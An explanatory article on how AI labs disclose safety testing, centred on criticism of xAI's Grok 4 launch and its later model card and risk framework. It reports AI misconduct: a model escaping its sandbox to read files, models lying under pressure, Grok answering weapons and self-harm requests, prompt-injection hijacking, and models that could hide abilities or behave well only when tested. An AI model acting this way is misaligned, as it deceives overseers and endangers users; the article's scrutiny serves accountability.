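# Public criticism by AI lab researchers of rival labs' safety disclosures

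## What AI companies promised to publish about model safety

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish a safety report with each one, describing the model's risks and the safety tests they ran. Researchers at one company sometimes object in public when a competitor's report is missing, late or lacks detail, or when no outsider tested the model. In July 2025, for example, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 without a safety report, and a researcher at its rival Anthropic objected (Beatrice Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, *Fortune*, 2025). It is unclear whether such criticism changes what companies disclose and test, or whether the press, customers and law better explain the changes.

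### Inside a system card

Developers usually report on a model's safety in a system card or model card (companies use the two names loosely), which describes the model's abilities, limits, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two versions with stricter and looser safeguards. It was published on 1 September 2026 and is more than 200 pages long. It begins with a short introduction on training data, followed by about thirty pages on the catastrophic risks that Anthropic tracks: help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and harmful action that the model takes on its own initiative. The next chapter covers cyberattacks. Two more cover everyday misuse, from self-harm to political bias, and the risks of using the model as an agent, such as the model obeying malicious instructions hidden in a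 web page.

The longest chapter, at nearly fifty pages, covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It includes results on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when pressed to lie. The card ends with a chapter on the model's possible welfare and forty pages of capability scores in coding, mathematics, medicine and office work.

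OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which appeared two days later, covers much of the same ground but has a separate chapter on the company's own use of the model before release. It also has a change log, which lists changes OpenAI made within three weeks of launch. The company corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, removed a chart and expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish. Anyone judging what a company disclosed at launch therefore needs the launch version of the card.

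Most disputes between labs centre on dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic counts any score at or above the expert average as notable. It considered this result alongside others, including exercises in which biosecurity specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model, and concluded that the model might be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

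A company's response to such a finding depends on its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity when it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even for use inside the company. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model's files, monitoring all of its internal work with tools and pausing any work that did not comply.

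Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that five leading developers have fuller frameworks than before, but that these have "weak teeth" because some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

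In external testing, people outside the company that built a model test it, ideally before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability on a cyber range, a mock network for practice attacks, and Anthropic reported the tests in the model's card. External tests still make up the smaller part of most cards. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Outside testers are also not always independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes second-party evaluators, whom the developer contracts, from third parties, who have no such tie.

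### What a reader can and cannot learn

The cards contain a fair amount of bad news about the developers' own products. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and that during external testing the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. From a good card, a reader can learn which tests the company chose to report, how the model scored and why the company thought release acceptable.

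The quality of the tests is much harder to judge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting checklist named STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed then available, but none contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

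The virology test shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on it, using a format in which each question has a single correct choice. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder format that requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. A reader with only the card would have missed this improvement. There is no sign of concealment, since OpenAI stated the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

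Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests.

Outsiders also cannot see the tests that a company ran but left out, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists among the "file-drawer" risks of evaluation reporting. They cannot repeat many of the reported tests either. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed an earlier Anthropic card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and complained that several of the strongest results depend on internal tools or on settings that the public cannot use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions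 to compromise safety research tasks, and Simula criticized Anthropic more sharply for putting that finding under a reassuring headline.

Some gaps have ordinary causes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the paper behind the checklist, points out that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Certain details of a weapons test could also help someone build the weapon. The paper recommends that the developer show those details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

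### The White House and Seoul promises

Critics of a missing or thin report usually cite promises the companies made to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations (including of dangerous capabilities, as far as responsible disclosure allows), the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies also promised internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, for a total of sixteen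 that does not include xAI.

xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. So did fifteen others, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as the news service MLex (2025) reported. In the text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertake to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promise to "publicly report" capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage risk. Finally, they agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Read literally, a company that uses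 no outside testers keeps this last promise by admitting it.

The difference between the two texts gives critics of Google a stronger case than critics of xAI, because Google signed a sentence about reports for new models that they can quote. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) notes that Google also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 with a similar clause on public reporting. The Seoul text doesn't mention a system card or a report for each release, so a critic of xAI must argue from the broader duty of transparency or from what other companies do. The second argument has some support, since the Seoul signatories list public reporting among the "current best practices" that they promise to implement.

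### What the promises leave open

Neither text sets a deadline for reporting on a model. The promise to publish a framework did have a date, so it was easy to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A late model report is harder to call a breach. When Google described its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as "forthcoming" in April 2025, critics could say that the model had already launched, but not that Google had missed a deadline.

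It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The July 2023 promise applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" refers to July 2023, the promise covers nearly every later flagship model. If it refers to the time of each release, a company need not publish a report on a model that only equals its rivals' best. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the signing company's own most advanced model. Under that wording, a company must publish a report on a model that beats its previous best, even if rivals have better ones, but not on a smaller and cheaper model. The Seoul definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. None of the texts defines a significant public release, so companies could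 dispute whether previews and upgrades count.

Companies also decide how much detail to publish. The White House text lists topics without saying how much to write on each, so one paragraph per topic would arguably be enough. Seoul signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and each company alone decides whether these exceptions apply.

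Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) encountered this vagueness in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored the sixteen White House signatories on evidence public by the end of 2024. They had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, and even then two scorers working separately agreed on only about three quarters of the 480 answers before discussion. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise in private would still lose points. Wang and colleagues also note that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and that such voluntary measures carry no penalties.

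### How a habit could become a norm

Without penalties, the promises depend on what people expect. Publishing system cards at launch is just a habit if companies do it because each finds it useful and nobody minds much if one stops. It becomes a norm once people treat a missing card as a fault that needs an excuse. This can happen without any law. One lab publishes, and rivals follow so as not to look careless. Customers, journalists and researchers get used to reading the cards, and eventually a launch without one is news. By July 2025 Nolan could call the system card "an industry-standard safety report". An accused company also shows whether it accepts this standard when it apologises for a delay or denies owing anybody a report.

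Companies need no such pressure to report their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising, and all sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored had done so. Publishing the parts of a report that do not help sales depends on the norm. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent in the same scoring, against 41 percent for the other companies. Peers holding one another to a standard could explain the gap, but the six members include most of the leading developers and most of the earliest signatories, so it may have existed anyway.

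Norms can also weaken. When Anthropic welcomed a California transparency law, it argued that writing existing voluntary practices into law would stop companies from quietly abandoning them as competition intensifies. Four measures show whether the norm is gaining or losing strength.

| Measure | Stronger norm | Weaker norm |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More developers publish a report for every major model | Developers skip models, or exempt them as previews |
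| Publication lag (days from a model's first public availability to its safety report) | The report appears on the day of release | The report follows weeks or months later |
| Content | Reports give methods, human comparisons and unwelcome results | Reports shrink to summaries and favourable scores |
| Outside testers | Outsiders test before release and the developer publishes what they found | No outsider tests the model, or the developer will not say |

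The first months of 2025 included examples of weakness on nearly every measure. OpenAI released Deep Research weeks before its system card, critics said Meta's Llama 4 report was short and lacked detail, and Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Improving on one measure can also worsen another. A company criticized for lateness can publish three pages on launch day, which eliminates the delay but sacrifices content, so a faster report after criticism is weak evidence of improvement until someone has read it.

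## How OpenAI and Anthropic researchers criticised the Grok 4 release

### The "MechaHitler" posts and the launch of Grok 4

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own website and app. It also has an account on the social network X, where it replies in public to users who tag it, and the trouble of July 2025 began there. Over the 4 July weekend Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No* (2025), counted what followed as the account's third embarrassment, after an odd quirk involving South Africa and an instruction not to criticize particular people.

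At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind the account. Over the next day the bot praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline after about 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk first said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". By 12 July the company had apologized and said the update had accidentally revived a set of old instructions. Its staff had experimented to find which instructions were responsible, and Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the three they named. These told the bot not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a hateful thread, matching the tone would push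 the bot toward hateful replies. xAI removed the old code and published the account's new instructions.

Grok 4 came out late on 9 July, the day after the posts. The posts had come from an earlier version of Grok, though much of the later commentary confused the two models. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes the livestream in which Musk and several xAI researchers presented the new model. They had it solve an advanced mathematics problem, draw two black holes colliding and estimate the Los Angeles Dodgers' chance of winning the next World Series. They also showed benchmark scores that put Grok 4 ahead of its rivals. Willison, in *Grok 4* (2025), could find no written version of these scores from xAI, which a system card would normally provide, and could not tell whether they belonged to Grok 4 or to Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version.

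xAI could not easily plead that this was a minor release. *Grok 4 Various Things* (2025), a review posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, found the model less useful in practice than its scores implied, but it also quoted an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4 scored 73 on that index, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70.

### What the two researchers wrote

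Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", which he called reckless and a break with the best practices of other major labs. KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI's 'reckless' safety culture* (2025) links to the post, whose identification number dates it to 13 July, four days after the launch. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, which Noor Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* (2025), took as a reference to their late system cards. But he argued that those companies "at least do something, anything" to assess a model before deployment and document what they find, while xAI does not.

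Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the release in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI #125* (2025). After acknowledging that he worked for a competitor, Barak said that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers but that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". He considered MechaHitler "the smallest problem" and objected that xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluations. He said it was unclear whether the model had received any safety training, since it gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Barak also objected to Grok's new companion mode, in which users talk to characters such as an anime girlfriend named Ani. He thought it tried to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

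Barak then compared xAI with its rivals. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish at least a model card with some evaluations. He added that users can easily talk DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, out of its safeguards, but that they at least sometimes have to do so.

Barak ended the thread by arguing more generally that everyday and catastrophic harms call for much the same work: evaluating models for risks, being open about the results, researching mitigations and monitoring models after release. People in AI safety often separate everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a distressed user, from catastrophic ones, such as a model helping to cause a mass-casualty attack. Barak compared the safety work to a muscle that the industry must exercise on today's fairly small problems to be prepared for larger ones.

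In the passages that the press quoted, neither researcher mentioned the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed. Both compared xAI with other companies, and Nolan, the *Fortune* reporter, brought up the commitments. The comparison was probably the better choice for a short post. An argument from the loosely worded Seoul text would have needed several steps, while anyone could see that the other labs had cards and xAI did not.

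### The missing report

The claim that xAI had published no safety report was the easiest of these to check, and everything outsiders found that month supported it. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that xAI had not yet published a model card or described how it built the model, and listed training methods and training data among the undisclosed details. Nolan asked xAI whether a system card existed or would be released, and got no answer.

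The comparison with other labs is sound on whether they publish reports, but weaker on when they publish them. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the reports on them. Grok 4 had been out for only four days on 13 July, so xAI's delay was not yet unusual.

xAI's position was also worse because it had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests, as Nolan pointed out, and because it gave no sign that a report was coming, whereas Google had at least described its own as forthcoming. When Marks wrote that xAI "does not" document its findings, he was describing a checkable record over several models and implicitly predicting that it would continue. That prediction was reasonable but proved wrong when xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

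Barak's comparison was easier to defend because he set such a low standard. Even a thin report like Meta's on Llama 4 qualifies as a model card "with some evaluations". Mowshowitz, who works for none of these companies, thought the thread "entirely too generous" for this reason. He considered the practices Barak described, and OpenAI's own, obviously necessary but plainly insufficient.

### What outsiders could learn by using Grok

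Several of the complaints concerned the product, so anyone with a subscription could investigate them. Marks pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about political subjects, including Israel and Palestine, and that xAI had not documented this behaviour. Willison, who had seen the same thing, told the Associated Press that a user could ask a pointed question and watch the model search X for what Musk had said about it. He links to the story in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* (2025). He thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended the behaviour.

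On 15 July xAI confirmed the behaviour in a statement that Willison added to his account. When asked for an opinion, the model reasoned that it had none as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. A second fault appeared when users asked for Grok 4's surname. It has none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that it had changed the model's instructions to address both problems and had published the changes.

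This made Marks's point about undocumented behaviour one of the best-supported claims of the week. It is less clear what the behaviour implies about xAI's testing. The company said it had spotted the problems "recently", which suggests that it had missed them before launch, but other developers also find faults in their models after release. Sarah Constantin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote of the MechaHitler posts that perhaps xAI was not careful enough, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will never do such things. The same distinction is useful here. Carelessness would be a problem with one company, which boycotts and bad publicity might correct, while a general lack of knowledge would call for more research and for caution about where anyone relies on these models. Mowshowitz believed both explanations were true.

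An independent test also supported Barak's statement that Grok gave dangerous advice. An anonymous tester using the name Eleventhsavi0r tried the model on 10 and 11 July and described the results on LessWrong in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). The tester avoided jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, such as an elaborate role-play. Most of the prompts were plain requests, sometimes with a note that they were for educational purposes. Grok 4 complied with requests in several categories that AI developers normally try to block, including weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm. The summaries of its reasoning often described a request as dangerous or illegal, but the model still answered it.

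By 15 July xAI had added simple keyword filters that blocked some queries. The tester reported that none of them stopped the methods in the post. The next day the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further protections afterwards.

These tests are good evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak that week. But they come from one anonymous person with a new account, who worked for two days and reported examples, not rates. The tester did not try the same requests on other companies' models, so the tests cannot show how far Grok was behind them. More importantly, the tests measured whether the model would answer, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the answer would really help someone cause harm. A model can refuse nothing and still be of little use to an attacker because its instructions are wrong or the same material is easy to find elsewhere.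 The tester did not try to establish whether Grok's answers would be useful to an attacker, and left out advanced biological weapons altogether.

A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that a model's existential danger depends on how capable it is, and training it to decline ugly requests has almost no effect on that. The commenter argued that critics who treat a rude or permissive chatbot as a sign of catastrophic risk are confusing that risk with "brand safety", meaning protection of the company's image. The tester mostly agreed, and thought the most serious present danger was to vulnerable people who might ask about self-harm. But the tester also worried that if xAI does not publish dangerous-capability results now, outsiders will have little evidence for judging a future Grok that might be able to hide its abilities during a test.

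Barak's argument about the muscle answers the same objection. He argued that a company that neglects the easier safety work is likely to neglect the harder work too, which could be true even if permissive answers are not catastrophic in themselves. Another commenter made a similar point, that capability matters more than refusals but the missing refusals are a sign of negligence at xAI. This is plausible, and people judge most organizations this way. But it is a claim about how companies develop over several years, so nothing observable in July 2025 would have confirmed or refuted it.

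The companions were new, and Barak offered no data on whether they made users more dependent, so his complaint about them rested more on judgement than on evidence. But Mowshowitz considered xAI's instructions for Ani alarming enough to advise people not to use it.

### Whether xAI had tested the model

The most serious accusation was that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities at all. Neither researcher was in a position to know whether this was true. Barak, unlike the other researcher, limited himself to what he could see, writing that there was no information about evaluations and that it was "unclear" whether any safety training had taken place.

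Marks was less careful. He wrote that other labs do something to assess safety before deployment "and document findings", and that xAI does not. This would be literally true if xAI ran tests but kept the results to itself, though most readers would take it to mean that xAI did no testing. Yet Marks also wondered on X what evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would seem to call for more safeguards. Asking these questions implies that there were some tests, and it is a stronger criticism than the flat denial because it does not depend on facts that only xAI had.

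Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. Nolan reported that Hendrycks gave no details of the results.

As an adviser to xAI, Hendrycks was better placed than Marks or Barak to know what the company had done, and being wrong could have damaged his reputation in AI safety. But he also had a tie to the company. His statement deserves some weight against the claim that xAI had done nothing, which was based only on the absence of a document and the product's behaviour. It does not cover training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the companions or the missing report. As reported, it also does not specify which dangers xAI tested for or whether it finished testing before 9 July.

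Hendrycks's reply is also compatible with the LessWrong results, because xAI could have measured what Grok 4 knew about dangerous subjects and then released it with poor safeguards. The anonymous tester first inferred from the model's behaviour that xAI had done little meaningful red-teaming. In a later comment, the tester wrote that the company did intend to catch dangerous requests with classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask, but that these worked badly. The comment suggests a failed attempt at safeguards more than no attempt. Even so, a modest amount of testing should have shown that the classifiers failed to block plain requests, so xAI either did not do that testing or released the model despite the results.

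### How the press reported the dispute

Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch reported the criticism on 16 July, and other outlets followed within about a day. Some of them worked from his story, as Al-Sibai acknowledges doing, so not all the articles were separate reporting. Nolan's piece on 17 July added more than most because she questioned xAI and compared the missing card with the company's Seoul promise.

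Press accounts tended to overstate what the researchers had written. KnowTechie referred to xAI's "refusal" to publish system cards, and Al-Sibai wrote that the company was refusing to publish safety research, though xAI had only been silent. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) attributed the criticism to researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic "and other labs". It also described xAI's whole culture as "reckless" and "completely irresponsible", whereas Marks had called it reckless to launch a model without documentation, and Barak had called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Al-Sibai also put DeepSeek on Barak's list of companies that publish model cards, though Barak had mentioned it only to compare how easily the models give dangerous answers.

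She goes too far at the end of her article when she argues that, without a model card, it doesn't much matter whether xAI did any testing. Private tests can still make users safer by leading a company to fix or delay a model. But without a model card, outsiders can't tell such a company from one that did nothing.

xAI's own conduct that month was uneven. It apologized for the MechaHitler posts within days, explained the Musk searches on 15 July, and published the revised instructions both times. On the safety report it was silent. It is tempting to conclude that public embarrassment moves xAI and criticism from peers does not, but the two requests were very different in size. An engineer can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, while a report on dangerous capabilities may take weeks, even when the tests are finished. Eight days of silence, from the launch to Nolan's article, cannot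 distinguish a company that was ignoring its critics from one that had started writing.

The missing report also did not stop xAI from winning business. In mid-July the company announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, according to *Grok 4 Various Things*. The department had similar deals with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which, unlike xAI, had published system cards.

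### What only xAI could answer

By late July there was little left to argue about in public. xAI had released a leading model with weak safeguards and no safety report, and had confirmed some of the odd behaviour that users found. On testing, an adviser's one-sentence statement conflicted with a competitor's inference, and more posts on X were not going to resolve the disagreement.

Outsiders could have tested Grok 4 further themselves, because xAI sold access to it through a programming interface. A specialist group could have run a virology or hacking test and compared the scores with those of other models, which would have helped to show how dangerous Grok 4 was. But much of the criticism was about whether xAI had looked for serious dangers before it released the model, what it found, and why it thought the result acceptable. Outside tests would not have shown what xAI knew on 9 July,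 because only the company had those records.

A useful report would therefore have named the tests, given their dates and scores, and stated whether xAI ran them with the safeguards on. It would also have stated what score would have stopped the release, since a company that decides this afterwards can approve almost anything. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, gives results under three headings: how easily people can abuse the model, what worrying tendencies it has, and which of its capabilities could be used to cause harm.

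## What xAI published after the criticism

The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after the model's launch and 38 days after Marks criticised xAI for not having one. xAI issued its first finished safety framework the same day. It has since published reports on at least six more models, some at launch and one seven weeks after.

### What the Grok 4 card contains

The card is only seven pages long, excluding references. xAI ran its tests on the version of Grok 4 it sells to developers, and ran some of them on the website version too.

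To measure how easily people could abuse Grok 4, xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes and had another model grade the answers. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and no more than 1 percent when xAI added a jailbreak. It did worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that a model carries out with tools, where it complied with 14 percent.

To test for worrying tendencies, xAI relied mainly on MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to lie. In one scenario, the model works in marketing for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent of the questions. The other 57 percent may include evasive answers and cases where the model had no settled belief, as well as honest answers.

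xAI removed the safeguards before measuring which of the model's abilities could help someone cause harm. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the developer version scored 60 percent and the website version 71 percent, while human experts average 22.1 percent. Both versions also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and xAI called biology its area of highest concern. Grok 4 solved 43 percent of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called CyBench. But xAI cited "third-party testing", without naming the third party, as evidence that the model was worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack. It did not test nuclear or radiological knowledge, on the grounds that governments restrict the information and monitor the materials. It concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall.

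xAI does not state whether it used the test's easier or harder format, so the comparison with the virologists needs some care. On the easier format, o3 scored 59 percent, compared with 44 percent on the harder one. If Grok 4's score fell by as much on the harder format, it would still be about twice the experts' average, so xAI's conclusion about biology probably holds.

### How far the card answers Marks

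Marks's question about which evaluations xAI had run is the one the card answers best. The card gives scores on eleven tests, most of them published benchmarks.

It is harder to tell whether xAI ran the tests properly. The card gives little detail on how the company tried to get the model's best performance, and one of its results turned out to be misleading. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, disclosed an error in the earlier cards. The company had translated its criminal requests into several languages but scored only the English ones. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the requests. Grok 4 might have done no better, since its near-zero rate was for English alone.

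*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, gives another reason for doubt. About a week after the card came out, he found that Grok still complied with a direct request for a procedure to make sarin, a nerve agent. A week later, it no longer did. He suspected that xAI's test requests were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated a wish to do harm. In the card, xAI describes the requests as "demonstrating clear intent", which partly supports his suspicion, since someone who wants help with a weapon can leave the intent out.

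Marks had also asked whether the results would call for more safeguards, and xAI's answer was yes. Because of Grok 4's abilities in biology, xAI had put filters on all its products to block detailed help with biological weapons, and it had done the same for chemical weapons. The card does not give the date on which xAI added these filters, and the tests covered the versions "now available to our customers", meaning those of August. The anonymous tester who tried Grok 4 in its first week had found only crude keyword filters by 15 July, and they were easy to avoid. xAI therefore seems likely to have added or rebuilt its filters after the launch, although this evidence is indirect because the tester did not try advanced biological weapons. If xAI did add or rebuild them then, it sold a model with expert-level knowledge of virology for up to six weeks without a safeguard that it later thought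 necessary.

The card also doesn't say when xAI ran the tests. Hendrycks's statement that xAI had evaluated dangerous capabilities is easier to believe now that there are results, but xAI could have produced them in August. xAI states in its next card, for a coding model, that it tested the model before release, but the Grok 4 card has no such statement. The Grok 4.1 card mentions "pre-deployment safety testing largely similar" to that in the Grok 4 card, which hints that xAI tested Grok 4 before release but doesn't confirm it.

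According to Stein-Perlman, the first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester, but xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August. xAI kept the claim about third-party testing, which readers could no longer check without the name, and did not announce the change or update the card's date. Stein-Perlman did not know why the name was removed. The institute may have objected to the wording or the publicity, or xAI may have described its role wrongly.

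### A framework with two numerical limits

xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025. In that draft it promised an updated version within three months, so the August text was about three months late.

The finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers the risks that people will use a model to do harm and that humans will lose control of it. It sets one numerical limit for each, which xAI calls its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". For misuse, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio. For loss of control, it must lie on fewer than half of the questions in the MASK benchmark.

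The misuse part is more carefully reasoned. xAI worked with SecureBio, RAND and others to identify steps where an attacker would need help, such as getting around controls on laboratory supplies or growing a pathogen in animal cells. Its filters are supposed to block detailed help with those steps. The framework is looser on disclosure. xAI says it "may publish" benchmark results and will share them with "relevant audiences" when it releases a major model.

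Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the MASK limit, arguing that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model escaping human control. MASK measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to, as a compliant assistant might. The more serious worry is a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well in tests so that its developer will release it, and such a model could get a perfect score. He also thought a limit of 50 percent would be far too high even if MASK did measure the right thing. He preferred Google DeepMind's plan to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and Anthropic's use of audits that search for hidden misalignment.

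He thought the misuse limit was on the right track but ineffective. xAI doesn't say whether a model has to meet it when users try jailbreaks, and a fixed set of questions can't show what happens when a determined user finds one jailbreak that works every time. He also dismissed xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its models. On the day xAI published the framework, reporters revealed that the company had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. xAI had not replied to the critique when he reposted it about three weeks after the framework came out.

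The argument about MASK is convincing, and xAI partly concedes it by acknowledging in its framework that a model may change its behaviour when it recognizes a test. But even a poor limit has an advantage over a vague promise because outsiders can see when a company breaks it, and they soon saw xAI break this one.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the broken limit

On 28 August, eight days after the date on the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast model for programming. TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* quotes the announcement, which offered the model free through GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other coding tools. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated two days earlier, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent.

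xAI did not mention the limit of 50 percent. It acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, since this taught the model to answer anything that was not clearly criminal. It then argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card it added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area it had measured, and so posed a low risk.

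The point about capability is the better of the two. A model weaker than one already on sale probably adds little danger, and if Stein-Perlman is right about MASK, exceeding the limit did no harm in itself. The point about coding is weak because xAI notes in the same card that people can use the model for general chat. Honesty also matters in programming, since a coding tool can report that it has fixed a fault when it hasn't. xAI later built a test for this problem and included it in the Grok 4.5 card.

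The card also includes an AgentDojo result that looks worse for a coding tool than the MASK score. AgentDojo measures how often hidden instructions can hijack a model as it works. Attackers succeeded 26.9 percent of the time, a result xAI described as robustness, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that the MASK limit has no exception for less capable models or for particular uses. That is true of the sentence that sets the limit, but the framework's last section allows that, for some types of release, the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI did not cite this passage or explain how it had weighed the two, and a limit it can set aside without mentioning it does not restrain it much. The framework's example is also a release to trusted parties, not a free offer to the public.

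Rocket Drew of The Information reported the breach about a month later under the headline *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Stein-Perlman told him that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The word "quietly" is only partly fair, since xAI published the score and gave its reasons, but a reader had to know the framework to see that anything was wrong.

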